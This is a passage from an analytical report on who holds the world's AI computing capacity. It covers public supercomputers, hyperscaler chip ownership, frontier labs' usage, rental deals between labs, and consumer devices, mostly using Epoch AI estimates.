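| Solstice, US | Announced | 200 MW, about 230,000 to 250,000 H100e |
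| Fluidstack campus, France (mixed) | Planned for 2028 | 1,000 MW, about 1.3 million H100e |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia (mixed) | Planned for 2030 | 500 MW, about 1.5 million H100e |
| Stargate UAE (mixed) | Planned for about 2029 | 1,000 MW, about 2.5 million H100e |

Epoch AI recorded the planned sizes in 2025, except for Solstice's, and derived several of them from little more than a power figure and a completion date. For the three running public machines, the table gives the power they drew during the TOP500 test. At full load they would draw more, about 50% more by Pilz and colleagues' estimate, not counting cooling.

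The American effort centres on the Genesis Mission, which *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) describes as a plan to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade. *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) puts the funding at $5 billion, less than the estimated hardware cost of Colossus. The mission's biggest machine is to be Solstice, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. In *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*, the Department of Energy promises 100,000 Blackwell chips for Solstice and 10,000 for a smaller machine, Equinox.

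Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and partners to build seven AI supercomputers for the U.S. gov't* reports a combined speed of up to 2,200 exaflops, or 2.2 × 10^21 operations per second, for the pair. That implies a speed per chip over four times the 8-bit figure that Epoch AI uses for Blackwell, so the total presumably relies on numbers shorter than 8 bits and on sparsity. It would therefore be a mistake to divide it by the speed of an H100, which gives 1.1 million H100e.

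Solstice would therefore give the Department of Energy about as much capacity as Abilene already had in December 2025, and about 5% of the capacity that Epoch AI recorded as planned for the full Abilene site. Solstice would also be about the size of the cluster that OpenAI used to train GPT-6 Astra, which had more than 100,000 Blackwell chips according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Goes Live on Oracle Cloud at Gigawatt Scale* (2026). Solstice will not be a purely public machine. ALCF's *Genesis Mission*, a page from Argonne's computing centre, describes the projects as public-private partnerships with Nvidia and Oracle.

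China's best-known recent state machine is LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, which entered the TOP500 list in first place in June 2026. It has no AI accelerators. In a test that allows lower-precision numbers, it reached 7.9 × 10^18 operations per second, equal to the peak 16-bit speed of about 8,000 H100s. It was a success for Chinese processor design but added little to China's AI capacity. Other state programmes are hard to measure because Chinese sources often give one total for a computing zone with several campuses, or count server racks instead of chips.

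Europe got its first exascale machine in 2025, when JUPITER reached exactly 10^18 operations per second in the TOP500 test. The European Commission has a larger plan for AI "gigafactories", and by June 2025, the month Abilene received its first chips, the Commission had 76 expressions of interest. A year later, construction had not begun on any gigafactory. Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than the site Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. They estimate that a large data centre typically takes 24 months from approval to first operation in the US and 42 in Germany. Europe 2031 projects that the continent will have about 2 gigawatts of public and private AI data centres by the end of 2026, slightly less than is planned for Abilene alone.

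Many smaller countries have bought national machines, but these are tiny by comparison. IT Brief UK reports that Kazakhstan's fastest supercomputer, which is open to government, academic and commercial users, reached 20.5 petaflops in the TOP500 test, about 1% of El Capitan's result.

The Gulf states have much larger plans. The Emirati company G42 plans to build and run a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi with American companies, and Stargate UAE will be part of it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the UAE can bring a large data centre into operation in about 22 months, the fastest of the ten countries they studied. Their estimate does not account for the war between the US and Iran, and Iran's military has publicly threatened Stargate UAE. Even if the campus opens on time, it may give the Emirati government little computing power of its own, because Epoch AI lists OpenAI as the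 user of Stargate UAE.

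## A few companies own the chips and AI labs rent them, 2022 to 2026

Five American companies own most of the private computing capacity, which has overtaken that of governments and universities: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost no chips and rent them from all of these companies except Meta, and from a few other firms, such as CoreWeave.

Nobody publishes a register of AI chips. Nvidia and its customers seldom disclose how many they have sold or bought, and OpenAI is the only leading lab to have disclosed its capacity over several years. Epoch AI estimates the rest from revenue, prices and electricity use, and guesses where that data is missing.

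### Counting the chips

Epoch AI first estimates how many chips each maker has sold. Nvidia reports its revenue from data-centre computing every quarter (a total of $111 billion for February to October 2025) and comments on which chips are selling. According to the *Methodology* for its sales data, Epoch AI uses these comments to split the revenue among chip types. It then divides each part by that chip type's average price, which it takes from press reports and analysts.

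If Nvidia took in $22 billion from H100s and H200s in one quarter of 2024, it would have sold 880,000 chips at $25,000 each or just under 690,000 at $32,000, the low and high ends of Epoch AI's price range for that year. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 790,000 in the third quarter of 2024, with a 90% range of 676,000 to 930,000.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave sales figures that can be used to check Epoch AI's model. He said the company had sold 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwells outside China by October 2025. The model estimated 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. Each Blackwell counts for about 2.5 H100e, so if Huang's round numbers are right, the model's total was about 0.85 million H100e too low, or around 4% of all the AI capacity sold by the end of 2025.

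Other makers disclose less. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and buys them from the chip company Broadcom. Epoch AI estimates the number of TPUs by taking its estimate of how much of Broadcom's AI revenue comes from Google and dividing it by an estimated price per chip, based on component costs and Broadcom's profit margin. For Huawei, it relies on analysts' estimates of how many chips the company shipped.

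The least certain figures are for Amazon's Trainium chips. In January 2026, Epoch AI said in a note to its sales data that it was relatively confident Amazon had received over 2 million Trainium2 chips. Amazon then disclosed a number, and in March Epoch AI cut its estimate from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million, according to the sales data's *Changelog* (2026). The cut removed about 0.7 million H100e from the estimate.

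### Dividing them among owners

Google kept the TPUs it designed, and Amazon its Trainiums, until the end of 2025, so the owners of those chips are easy to identify. Nvidia's chips are harder to trace because many reach their final owner through a server maker, and Nvidia says only that its biggest cloud customers together bring in about half of its data-centre revenue.

To split that half, Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership data starts from analysts' estimates. Analysts at Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft accounted for about 19% of Nvidia's total revenue in 2024. Data-centre sales made up 88% of that revenue, so Microsoft's share of those sales was a little over 21%. The same calculation gives 11% for Meta and 8% each for Amazon and Google.

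These estimates stop around the start of 2025, and Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing capacity in 2025 as in 2024. Epoch AI extends the estimates by looking at what the buyers spent on buildings and equipment. If Meta had still accounted for 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, Nvidia would have received a smaller share of Meta's capital spending than the year before. That seems unlikely during an AI boom, so Epoch AI raised Meta's share of Nvidia's revenue to about 13%. Oracle spent half as much as Meta, but it leases its buildings and spends nearly everything on equipment. Epoch AI therefore puts Oracle's share at 7% to 8%, rather than the 6% that its total spending would suggest.

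In the last step, Epoch AI raises the hyperscalers' chip counts to account for bulk discounts. If hyperscalers make up half the market and pay 10% less than everyone else, the average price is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.95 of the full price. A hyperscaler pays 0.90, so each dollar buys it 0.95 / 0.90 ≈ 1.06 times as many chips as it would at the average price. With a 5% discount, the factor is 1.03.

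The individual shares are less reliable than the total for all five, because an error in how Nvidia's sales divide among the five would not change their combined share. In January 2024 Meta said it planned to buy 340,000 Hoppers that year, but Omdia later estimated that it had bought 224,000. Meta has not said which figure is closer. Capital spending is little help in estimating how much Google and Amazon bought from Nvidia, since both also spend heavily on their own chips and Amazon builds warehouses.

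Some smaller owners are easier to measure. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, publishes the power capacity of its data centres, which reached 850 megawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this capacity to chips and adds those awaiting installation, for a total of about 852,000 H100e. It estimates that SpaceX has about 550,000 H100e by adding up the company's two large sites in Memphis.

Smuggling past American export controls is another reason China's share is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% of the world total, leaving out smuggled chips. Epoch AI has since estimated that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China in 2024 and 2025. Most of these chips seem to have passed through server builders and small Asian clouds, so they are probably already in the world total under other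 owners. Counting them as Chinese-owned would raise China's share to between about 7% and 13%. A separate estimate from customs records, listed in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, is that about 10% of the AI capacity sold since 2022 ended up in China, including chips made there.

### The five largest owners

The five hyperscalers owned 63% of the world's AI capacity in the first quarter of 2024 and 71% in the last quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Google had the most, with about 5 million H100e, or a quarter of the world total. Nearly 4 million of that was in TPUs. Microsoft had just under 3.5 million H100e, Amazon about 2.5 million, Meta about 2.3 million and Oracle just over 1 million.

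The five own only about 60% of the AI capacity in Nvidia chips. Their overall share is higher because Google and Amazon also own the chips they designed for themselves. Nvidia's sales may be spreading across more customers. The company said that customers outside the top five led its growth in the quarter ending in January 2026.

Other figures from Epoch AI look inconsistent with these. A newsletter item by Epoch AI says the five control about two-thirds of the world's compute, up from about 60% at the start of 2024. The likely reason is an error that Epoch AI corrected on 15 April 2026. As Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for the ownership data explains, the group had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category, so they counted twice. This added about 1 million H100e, or 5%, to the world total. Dividing 71% by 1.05 gives 68%. Dividing 63% by 1.05 gives 60%, if the error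 was proportionally as large in early 2024. The double counting is therefore big enough to account for both older figures. (The announcement that launched the data has a date of 6 April but already gives "over 70%", perhaps because Epoch AI revised it later.)

Epoch AI also gives "over 60%" as the share of the world's AI capacity that comes from chips made by Nvidia, regardless of who bought them.

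These shares are all based on 8-bit operations, which are a better measure of capacity for training than for inference. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced a separate index for inference that also includes memory and the links between chips. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold. The owners of the newest chips may therefore have a larger share of the capacity to run agents than of total H100e.

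### How much the labs use

In September 2026 Epoch AI published estimates of the computing capacity available to five frontier labs in December 2025. The estimates include capacity used for research, training and inference, regardless of who owns the chips. Meta Superintelligence Labs is Meta's AI research division, and SpaceXAI is the former xAI.

| Lab | H100e, December 2025 | 90% range | Main evidence |
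|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | OpenAI's figures for its power capacity |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Google's fleet and a guess at the lab's part of it |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Meta's fleet and a guess at the lab's part of it |
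| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | Capacity of known data centres |

OpenAI's figure is among the most reliable. The lab said it had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI assumes its chips were the same mix of types that Nvidia had been selling. A second method, based on spending, gives almost the same answer. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, enough at the prices of the time to rent about 1.64 million H100e by the end of the year.

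Anthropic's figure is based on a claim by its rival OpenAI, which told investors in a memo that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, roughly three-quarters of OpenAI's own. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) multiplies this by about 865 H100e per megawatt to get 1.19 million. But Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on computing that year. It may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips than OpenAI paid for Nvidia's. Amazon's Indiana campus, built for Anthropic, supports a total above a million H100e. It had about 470,000 by itself, and Anthropic also rented Nvidia chips and TPUs elsewhere.

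For DeepMind, Epoch AI starts with the nearly 5 million H100e that Google owned and assumes 69% were running, which leaves 3.42 million. Google's finance chief said about half of the company's AI computing served its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models used 35% of the cloud half, because businesses reach them through Google's cloud, and that DeepMind used 57% of the other half. The average is 46%, and 46% of 3.42 million is 1.58 million. Epoch AI uses a similar calculation for Meta and assigns the lab about half of Meta's running chips. It describes its range for that share as "pretty rough and 'vibe-sy'".

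The five medians add up to 6.13 million H100e. (The more detailed documentation puts SpaceXAI at 635,000 instead of 615,000, which makes almost no difference.) To calculate their share of the world's capacity, we need to know how much was in use. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but chips spend time in storage, in transit and in unfinished data centres before they run. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) therefore estimates the capacity in use from cumulative sales three or six months earlier.

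| Delay between sale and use | World capacity in use | Five labs' share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 million H100e | 31% |
| Three months | 16 million H100e | 38% |
| Six months | 12 million H100e | 51% |

This exaggerates the effect of the delay, because the estimates for DeepMind and Meta already assume a delay of about three months. With no delay, all of Google's and Meta's chips would have been running, and their labs would have had more chips to use. With a six-month delay, only about 55% of Google's chips and 62% of Meta's would have been running. Adjusting those two labs' figures to match puts the five labs' combined share at about 36% with no delay and 47% with a six-month delay. Both figures agree with Epoch AI's conclusion that the five labs probably used less than half of the world's AI capacity.

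The five labs' share also depends on which chips are counted. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers on chips that are probably not in OpenAI's total. Including them could raise OpenAI's capacity by as much as a quarter, which would add nearly three percentage points to the five labs' share if the delay is three months. However, OpenAI could not move those chips to research, because Microsoft controls them. Epoch AI does count the equivalent chips for Anthropic, because Anthropic pays for them.

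Use was therefore much less concentrated than ownership. The five largest owners owned 71% of the capacity, while the five labs used between a third and a half. OpenAI, probably the largest user, used about 11% with a three-month delay. Google had about twice as much running as OpenAI, but had to share it among DeepMind, its products and its cloud customers, including Anthropic.

### The rest of the world's AI capacity

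Allowing for a three-month delay, about 10 million H100e were running outside the five labs. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of these, but its median estimates for Google and Meta account for some of them.

Meta used about 0.8 million H100e for its main business, mostly for recommender systems, which choose the posts and ads each person sees. These systems now use large neural networks with the same general design as language models, and Meta trains them on thousands of chips. They support an advertising business worth over $200 billion a year, so Meta has good reason to keep giving them chips even while it tries to catch up in frontier AI. Google used about 0.7 million H100e for advertising, search, maps and other internal work outside DeepMind. About 1.1 million more went to Google's cloud customers, though the labs' total already includes Anthropic's share of that.

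Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle rent chips to many other companies, and Microsoft and Amazon also have their own AI labs. Epoch AI doesn't know how much capacity those two labs use, but says it could be a lot. The neoclouds include dozens of smaller companies that rent out chips. Customers of the neoclouds and the large clouds include less prominent model developers, firms that run open-weight models, and others that use AI for images, sound, biology or robotics. Some companies buy chips for their own use. Tesla said it had 120,000 H100e for developing AI, mainly for its cars, in September 2025.

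So AI labs compete for capacity with advertising systems as well as with each other. An owner could move many of these chips to other AI work, but Google and Meta would lose revenue, and a cloud company would first have to break its customers' contracts or wait for them to end.

### Renting from a rival

In 2025 OpenAI rented chips mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. OpenAI, which already had a deal with Google, signed with Amazon in February 2026, and Anthropic signed with CoreWeave in April.

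In May, Anthropic rented Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, from SpaceX, which had until then used it for its own lab. Colossus 1 has about 200,000 Hoppers and 30,000 Blackwells, or roughly 280,000 H100e. The rent of $1.25 billion a month, which an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed to Techopedia, also covers part of the newer Colossus 2 site elsewhere in the Memphis area.

SpaceX still owns the chips, so the deal changes only Epoch AI's data on who uses them. If it had happened in December 2025, Anthropic's total would have risen from 1.19 to 1.47 million H100e and SpaceXAI's would have fallen from 0.62 to 0.34 million. By mid-2026 SpaceX had expanded to about 1.4 million H100e, or about 1.1 million without Colossus 1. Anthropic may also have been using some of that 1.1 million.

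A lab that rents can grow this quickly because it takes over chips that are already running, but it is less sure of keeping them than a lab that owns its chips. SemiAnalysis describes five-year contracts as typical in this market, but the Colossus contract as first signed let either side leave on 90 days' notice.

SpaceX has other customers besides Anthropic. Google, which owns more AI capacity than any other company, agreed to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX starting in October 2026. Meta, another of the five largest owners, also rents chips.

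| Tenant | Owner | Reported terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | SpaceX | $1.25 billion a month from May 2026, before the second agreement |
| Google | SpaceX | $920 million a month from October 2026 |
| Reflection AI | SpaceX | $150 million a month |
| Meta | CoreWeave | $14.2 billion in total, through 2031 |
| Meta | Google | $10 billion over six years |
| Meta | Nebius | $3 billion over five years |

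Google's price suggests how scarce capacity had become. Epoch AI assumes the chips are Blackwells, in which case 110,000 of them equal about 280,000 H100e. At 730 hours a month, $920 million a month is about $4.50 per H100e-hour. Long contracts cost $1.30 to $1.60 in August 2025, and Epoch AI reports that rental prices rose by around 30% in 2026, as of May. Google therefore seems to have paid at least twice the going rate, unless the contract includes more than the chips.

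### Labs begin to buy

The labs have started to depend less on the hyperscalers. In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic ordered $21 billion of TPUs directly from Broadcom. Epoch AI estimates that the 1 gigawatt planned for 2026 would need about 600,000 chips, or 10% to 20% of the year's TPU production. At 2.3 H100e each, those chips would equal nearly 1.4 million H100e, more than all the computing power Anthropic could use at the end of 2025. Few if any had arrived by then, so they do not affect the 71%.

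Deliveries have since picked up. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* quotes Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, on growing shipments of TPUs for Anthropic and of custom chips for OpenAI and Meta. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with a capacity of 2 million H100e. That is twice the capacity it shipped in the previous quarter and 40% of all the computing capacity Google owned at the end of 2025. Epoch AI has not yet said how much went to Anthropic.

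Spending has also risen steeply. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At that pace it would spend close to $40 billion a year. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend about $50 billion in 2026. The gap between the two companies is much narrower than in 2025, when Anthropic spent less than half as much as OpenAI.

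Most of the new commitments are still to rent. City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal* reports that Anthropic will have access to about 3.5 gigawatts of Google's TPUs from 2027, well over twice Anthropic's estimated total capacity at the end of 2025. The figure in the headline of The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* is the total for all its recent agreements. It covers many years and includes capacity that does not exist yet, so it is a poor measure of what Anthropic can use today.

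Even when a lab buys chips, someone else usually provides the money. Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it would invest $50 billion in American data centres, when its revenue was under $9 billion a year. Epoch AI has traced nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the plan. Broadcom has also arranged with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to supply more than 20 gigawatts of capacity to OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. According to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, the first $35 billion, for 1 gigawatt of Anthropic's capacity, closed in June. Lenders on this scale may acquire claims on the chips, so their ownership may be unclear even after the labs stop renting from the hyperscalers.

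## How much computing power consumers still hold

Epoch AI's count of 20 million H100e covers only flagship AI chips. It leaves out phones, PCs, consoles and gaming cards, the kinds of device that had most of the world's computing power in 2007. The combined theoretical speed of these devices may still be about the same as that of all the AI chips. But they could do much less AI work, mainly because each has little memory and most are switched off, busy or running on a battery.

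### Adding up the devices

A rough total comes from multiplying the number of devices of each type by a typical 8-bit speed.

The number of smartphones is the best-documented input. Kang (2025), in *Smartphone Installed Base and Forecast, 2016-2029*, projects 4.39 billion in use by 2028. The number grew 2% in 2025, according to TelecomLead's *Global Smartphone Installed Base Grows 2% in 2025*. Working back from the 2028 figure at that rate gives 4.1 billion at the end of 2025. This is probably a little low, because TelecomLead also reports that Apple and Samsung each had over a billion phones in use. 9to5Mac's *iPhone now accounts for nearly one in four active smartphones worldwide* puts their combined share at 44%, so the total should be above 4.5 billion. For a high case, *Smartphone market* (2026), from the Swiss telecoms regulator ComCom, cites 7.4 billion smartphone contracts. That exceeds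 the number of phones, since some people have two contracts.

Typical speeds are harder to find. Apple advertised 11 trillion operations per second for the AI circuits in its 2020 iPhones. Nearly a quarter of the phones in use are iPhones, and people replace phones about every four years, so iPhones alone should bring the average for all phones to around 2 trillion. The high case assumes 10 trillion. Newer phones are faster, and Deloitte says people bought hundreds of millions of phones and PCs with AI circuits in 2025.

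The remaining inputs are round-number assumptions, guided by the speeds of a few machines. In *Well, I Can Hammer the CPUs & the GPUs & the NPUs*, DeLong (2026) rates a high-end Apple desktop at about 100 trillion 8-bit operations per second, far faster than an ordinary PC. Nvidia's RTX 3060, a mid-range gaming card from 2021, is about as fast as that desktop. Many older cards are much slower.

| Device | Low case | High case |
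|---|---|---|
| Smartphones | 4.1 billion at 2 trillion = 4.1 million H100e | 7.4 billion at 10 trillion = 37 million H100e |
| PCs, without graphics cards | 1 billion at 2 trillion = 1 million H100e | 1.5 billion at 10 trillion = 7.5 million H100e |
| Graphics cards | 100 million at 50 trillion = 2.5 million H100e | 250 million at 150 trillion = 19 million H100e |
| Consoles | 100 million at 10 trillion = 0.5 million H100e | 200 million at 40 trillion = 4 million H100e |
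| Total | 8 million H100e | 67 million H100e |

Consumer devices would therefore have between 29% and 77% of the combined 8-bit capacity of consumer devices and AI chips. Each figure takes all eight inputs from the same end of their ranges, so the true share is probably between them. A middle value of 23 million H100e would give consumer devices just over half. The estimate doesn't separate office PCs from home PCs, so some of this capacity belongs to employers.

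The total for AI chips affects the consumer share less than these inputs do. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave an earlier total of more than 15 million H100e, and *The State of AI Compute* (Cuofano, 2026) gives 21.3 million for the end of 2025. Using either figure would change the consumer share by no more than about seven percentage points.

The consumer share is also falling. AI chip capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026. If people replaced a quarter of their devices in that time with ones twice as fast, consumer capacity grew by only 25%. The same calculation for late 2026 puts the consumer share between 16% and 62%.

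### Memory bandwidth and free time

Consumers hold a larger share of the world's memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can fetch data from their memory. An H100 fetches about 3.4 terabytes per second. If the world's AI chips have the same bandwidth per H100e, they total 67 million terabytes per second. A phone fetches perhaps 15 to 50 gigabytes per second, a PC 30 to 60, a console 50 to 300 and a graphics card 200 to 400. These are again assumed averages, but they imply that the billions of consumer devices total 117 million to 620 million terabytes per second.

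Consumer devices supply less computing power than AI chips once only the capacity realistically free for AI work is counted. DeLong describes most devices outside data centres as short of battery power, idle or closed off by security systems. A phone that ran a model all day would soon get hot and run out of battery, and console makers decide what software their machines run. That leaves PCs and graphics cards, which total 3.5 to 26 million H100e. If they were switched on and available for AI for about an hour a day in the low case and six hours in the high case, they would supply the equivalent of 0.2 to 6.6 million H100e running around the clock, compared with about 16 million H100e of AI chips in operation.

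| Measure | AI chips | Consumer devices | Consumer share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit speed | 20 million H100e | 8 to 67 million H100e | 29% to 77% |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 67 million | 117 to 620 million | 63% to 90% |
| Free for AI work | 16 million H100e | 0.2 to 6.6 million H100e | 1% to 29% |

Adding every phone for an hour a day would raise the last figure only to about a third. The low end seems more realistic for now, since few people have reason to run AI on their own PC for an hour every day. Whether anyone could combine these machines for one large job is a separate question.

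### DeLong's guess and Sweeney's 30 gigawatts

DeLong, an economist at Berkeley, guessed in May 2026 that most of the world's computing power is in phones and personal computers. He put the world total at 10^22 operations per second, with 4 × 10^20 in data centres and other heavily used systems. Epoch AI's count implies 4 × 10^22 for AI chips alone, which is 100 times his data-centre figure and four times his world total.

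If his data-centre figure were the only mistake, consumers would have about 19% and his claim would be wrong. But his figure for everything else, 9.6 × 10^21, also looks too low, at about 60% of the low case above. So he may still be right about installed capacity, though his numbers don't support the claim. He presented them as guesses and was more interested in idle machines than in ownership. He thought the data centres did about 80% of the world's useful computing at any moment, despite having so little of the capacity, and the corrected figure would make their share even larger.

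Tim Sweeney, the chief executive of Epic Games, made a similar comparison in electricity. After the chipmaker AMD agreed to supply Meta with up to 6 gigawatts of computing, Sweeney said that the machines used to play Epic's game Fortnite amount to 30 gigawatts. Zuhair explains in *Fortnite Gamers’ PCs Have More Combined Compute Than the Top 500 Supercomputers* that this figure counts all the players' machines, which are never all running at once. Fortnite has 110 to 120 million monthly players, so the claim works out at about 260 watts each, which is reasonable for a gaming PC in use.

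Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold through 2025 would also need about 30 gigawatts, including 12 for the chips themselves and the rest for cooling, networking and other equipment. But if the average Fortnite machine performs 50 trillion 8-bit operations per second, 115 million of them are only as fast as about 3 million H100e, a seventh of the AI chips' total. That would still be far more than the public supercomputers in the headline, but most of it is available only when the players have left their machines on while doing something else.

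### How the balance changed

Graphics chips in homes and offices were still well ahead in total computing power in early 2023. AI Impacts' *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023) estimated that the world's graphics processors and Google TPUs could together perform 4 × 10^21 operations per second, with a range of 1.4 to 7.8 × 10^21. TPUs contributed less than 1% of the total. AI Impacts multiplied consulting firms' estimates of annual world spending on graphics processors by the speed a dollar bought that year, then removed chips that had probably failed. The central case assumed that a chip lasts six years on average, and the high case assumed that every chip made since 2010 still worked.

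The estimate mainly uses 32-bit speeds, so it can't be compared directly with the figure of 4 × 10^22 for today's AI chips, which counts 8-bit operations. A typical gaming card does 8-bit arithmetic several times faster than 32-bit, and an H100 does it about 30 times faster than 32-bit.

AI Impacts' total can be used to check who had the capacity in 2023. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia earned $11.3 billion from data-centre computing in the year to January 2023, and its main AI chip, the A100, cost $10,000 to $15,000. That would have bought at most 1.1 million A100s. Those chips would have provided about 0.6% of AI Impacts' total at 32-bit precision, and only about 9% even at 16-bit precision, where they are much faster. Counting chips bought in earlier years would raise these shares, but annual sales were smaller then. Nearly all the remaining capacity was in ordinary computers.

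Nvidia's revenue since then gives an idea of where new chips have gone. The figures for 2016 and 2017 are from *NVIDIA Reports Q4 2017 And Fiscal 2017 Results* (Howse, 2017), and those for 2018 are from Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2018 Results*. The last two rows come from Nvidia's January results (Nvidia, 2026) and its October results.

| Quarter ending | Gaming revenue | Data-centre revenue | Data centres' share of all revenue |
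|---|---|---|---|
| January 2016 | $0.81 billion | $0.10 billion | 7% |
| January 2017 | $1.35 billion | $0.30 billion | 14% |
| January 2018 | $1.74 billion | $0.61 billion | 21% |
| January 2026 | $3.7 billion | $62.3 billion | 91% |
| October 2026 | No longer separate | $107.6 billion | 93% |

Nvidia's gaming revenue grew more than fourfold in the ten years to January 2026, while its data-centre revenue grew over 600-fold. Nvidia then stopped reporting gaming separately. It now combines everything outside data centres as "Edge Computing", which Nvidia (2026) says includes PCs, consoles, workstations, robots, cars and mobile-network equipment. Our World in Data's *NVIDIA's quarterly revenue by market segment* (2026) compares eight quarters reported both ways and finds that the new category equals the sum of the four old ones outside data centres. Blackwood (2026) calculates in *Nvidia third-quarter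 revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* that Edge Computing brought in $8.2 billion in the latest quarter, but the consumer share is unknown.

Revenue exaggerates the shift to data centres, because gaming cards cost less for the same speed. Nvidia's best gaming card, the RTX 5090, performs about 840 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 0.42 H100e. At $2,500, it costs about $6,000 per H100e, compared with about $15,000 for a Blackwell data-centre chip at Epoch AI's prices. In the year to January 2026, Nvidia's revenue from data centres was 12 times its revenue from gaming ($193.7 billion and $16.0 billion). If the price difference held across Nvidia's range, the data-centre chips sold that year had about five times the combined 8-bit speed of the gaming chips. Some gaming cards also go to people who use them for AI work.

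A growing part of Nvidia's data-centre revenue comes from outside the largest companies. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) lists $47.5 billion from smaller AI clouds, industry and other businesses in the October quarter, almost triple the figure a year earlier. These buyers also put their chips in data centres, so the growth doesn't add to the computing power households hold.

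### The memory shortage

Scarce memory made it harder for consumers to add computing power in 2025 and 2026. AI servers and home devices depend on the same few memory manufacturers. Nvidia's sales outside data centres rose 29% in the year to April 2026 on demand for workstations, but Wccftech reports that high memory and system prices slowed demand for consumer PCs.

Graphics cards also became more expensive. The RTX 5090 cost less than $2,500 in 2025, when Epoch AI tested what it could run. In 2026 it was selling for over $4,000, according to PCGamesN's *Nvidia is so dominated by AI, it no longer sees gaming GPUs*. That is nearly $10,000 per H100e, which removes much of its price advantage over data-centre chips. The FPS Review (2026) noted in May that Nvidia had not launched a new graphics card that year.

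Sales outside data centres have kept growing, and were 42% higher in the October quarter than a year earlier. This category combines gaming cards with products for workstations and cars, so it doesn't show whether consumer sales recovered. The shortage makes it less likely that home machines will soon have much more memory, which they need to run better models.

### What a home machine can run

A home user can run only open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. DeLong ran one on an Apple desktop with 36 gigabytes of memory to read a scanned French book and translate it into English. The job took five hours, and he hadn't yet checked the quality of the translation.

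In 2025 Epoch AI found that one RTX 5090, a top consumer graphics card, could run models as capable as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. It compared models of up to 40 billion parameters with frontier models on four measures, including tests of scientific knowledge and a ranking based on users' preferences. Epoch AI warned that the lag may be somewhat longer in real use, because small open-weight models are more likely to be tuned for particular tests. If frontier progress speeds up, the gap in ability could also grow while the lag in months stays the same.

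Phones are further behind. Tunguz, an investor, wrote that Google's free Gemma 4 E4B runs on a phone and matches GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model from 23 months earlier. He based the comparison on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. A model can do well on those and still be much worse at long tasks or at recalling facts. Tunguz's estimate that laptops are three to four months behind also looks optimistic, because Epoch AI found a longer delay for a top gaming card.

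The main limit on home machines is memory. A model has to fit in the memory attached to the chip to run at full speed. A model with 40 billion 8-bit parameters takes up 40 gigabytes. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, so the user has to shorten the parameters, usually to about 4 bits. This makes the model somewhat less accurate but reduces it to 20 gigabytes, which leaves room for the text it is working on.

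Memory bandwidth then limits the speed, because the chip has to read all 20 gigabytes again for each token. Some designs use only part of the model at a time, but the rest still has to be in memory. The RTX 5090 reads about 1.8 terabytes per second, so it can produce at most 90 tokens a second for one user. An ordinary PC that reads 50 gigabytes per second could produce two or three.

Each token takes roughly two operations per parameter, or 80 billion in this case. At 90 tokens a second, the RTX 5090 would perform about 7 trillion operations per second, less than 1% of its 8-bit peak. Data centres reduce this waste by handling many requests together, but a single home user rarely has enough requests to do the same. H100e figures therefore overstate the usable computing power of home machines, even when they are running AI.

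A larger model, with a trillion parameters at 4 bits each, would need 500 gigabytes of memory, or 16 RTX 5090s. At 2026 prices, those cards would cost over $64,000, not including the computers to put them in.

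## Whether scattered computers can work as one

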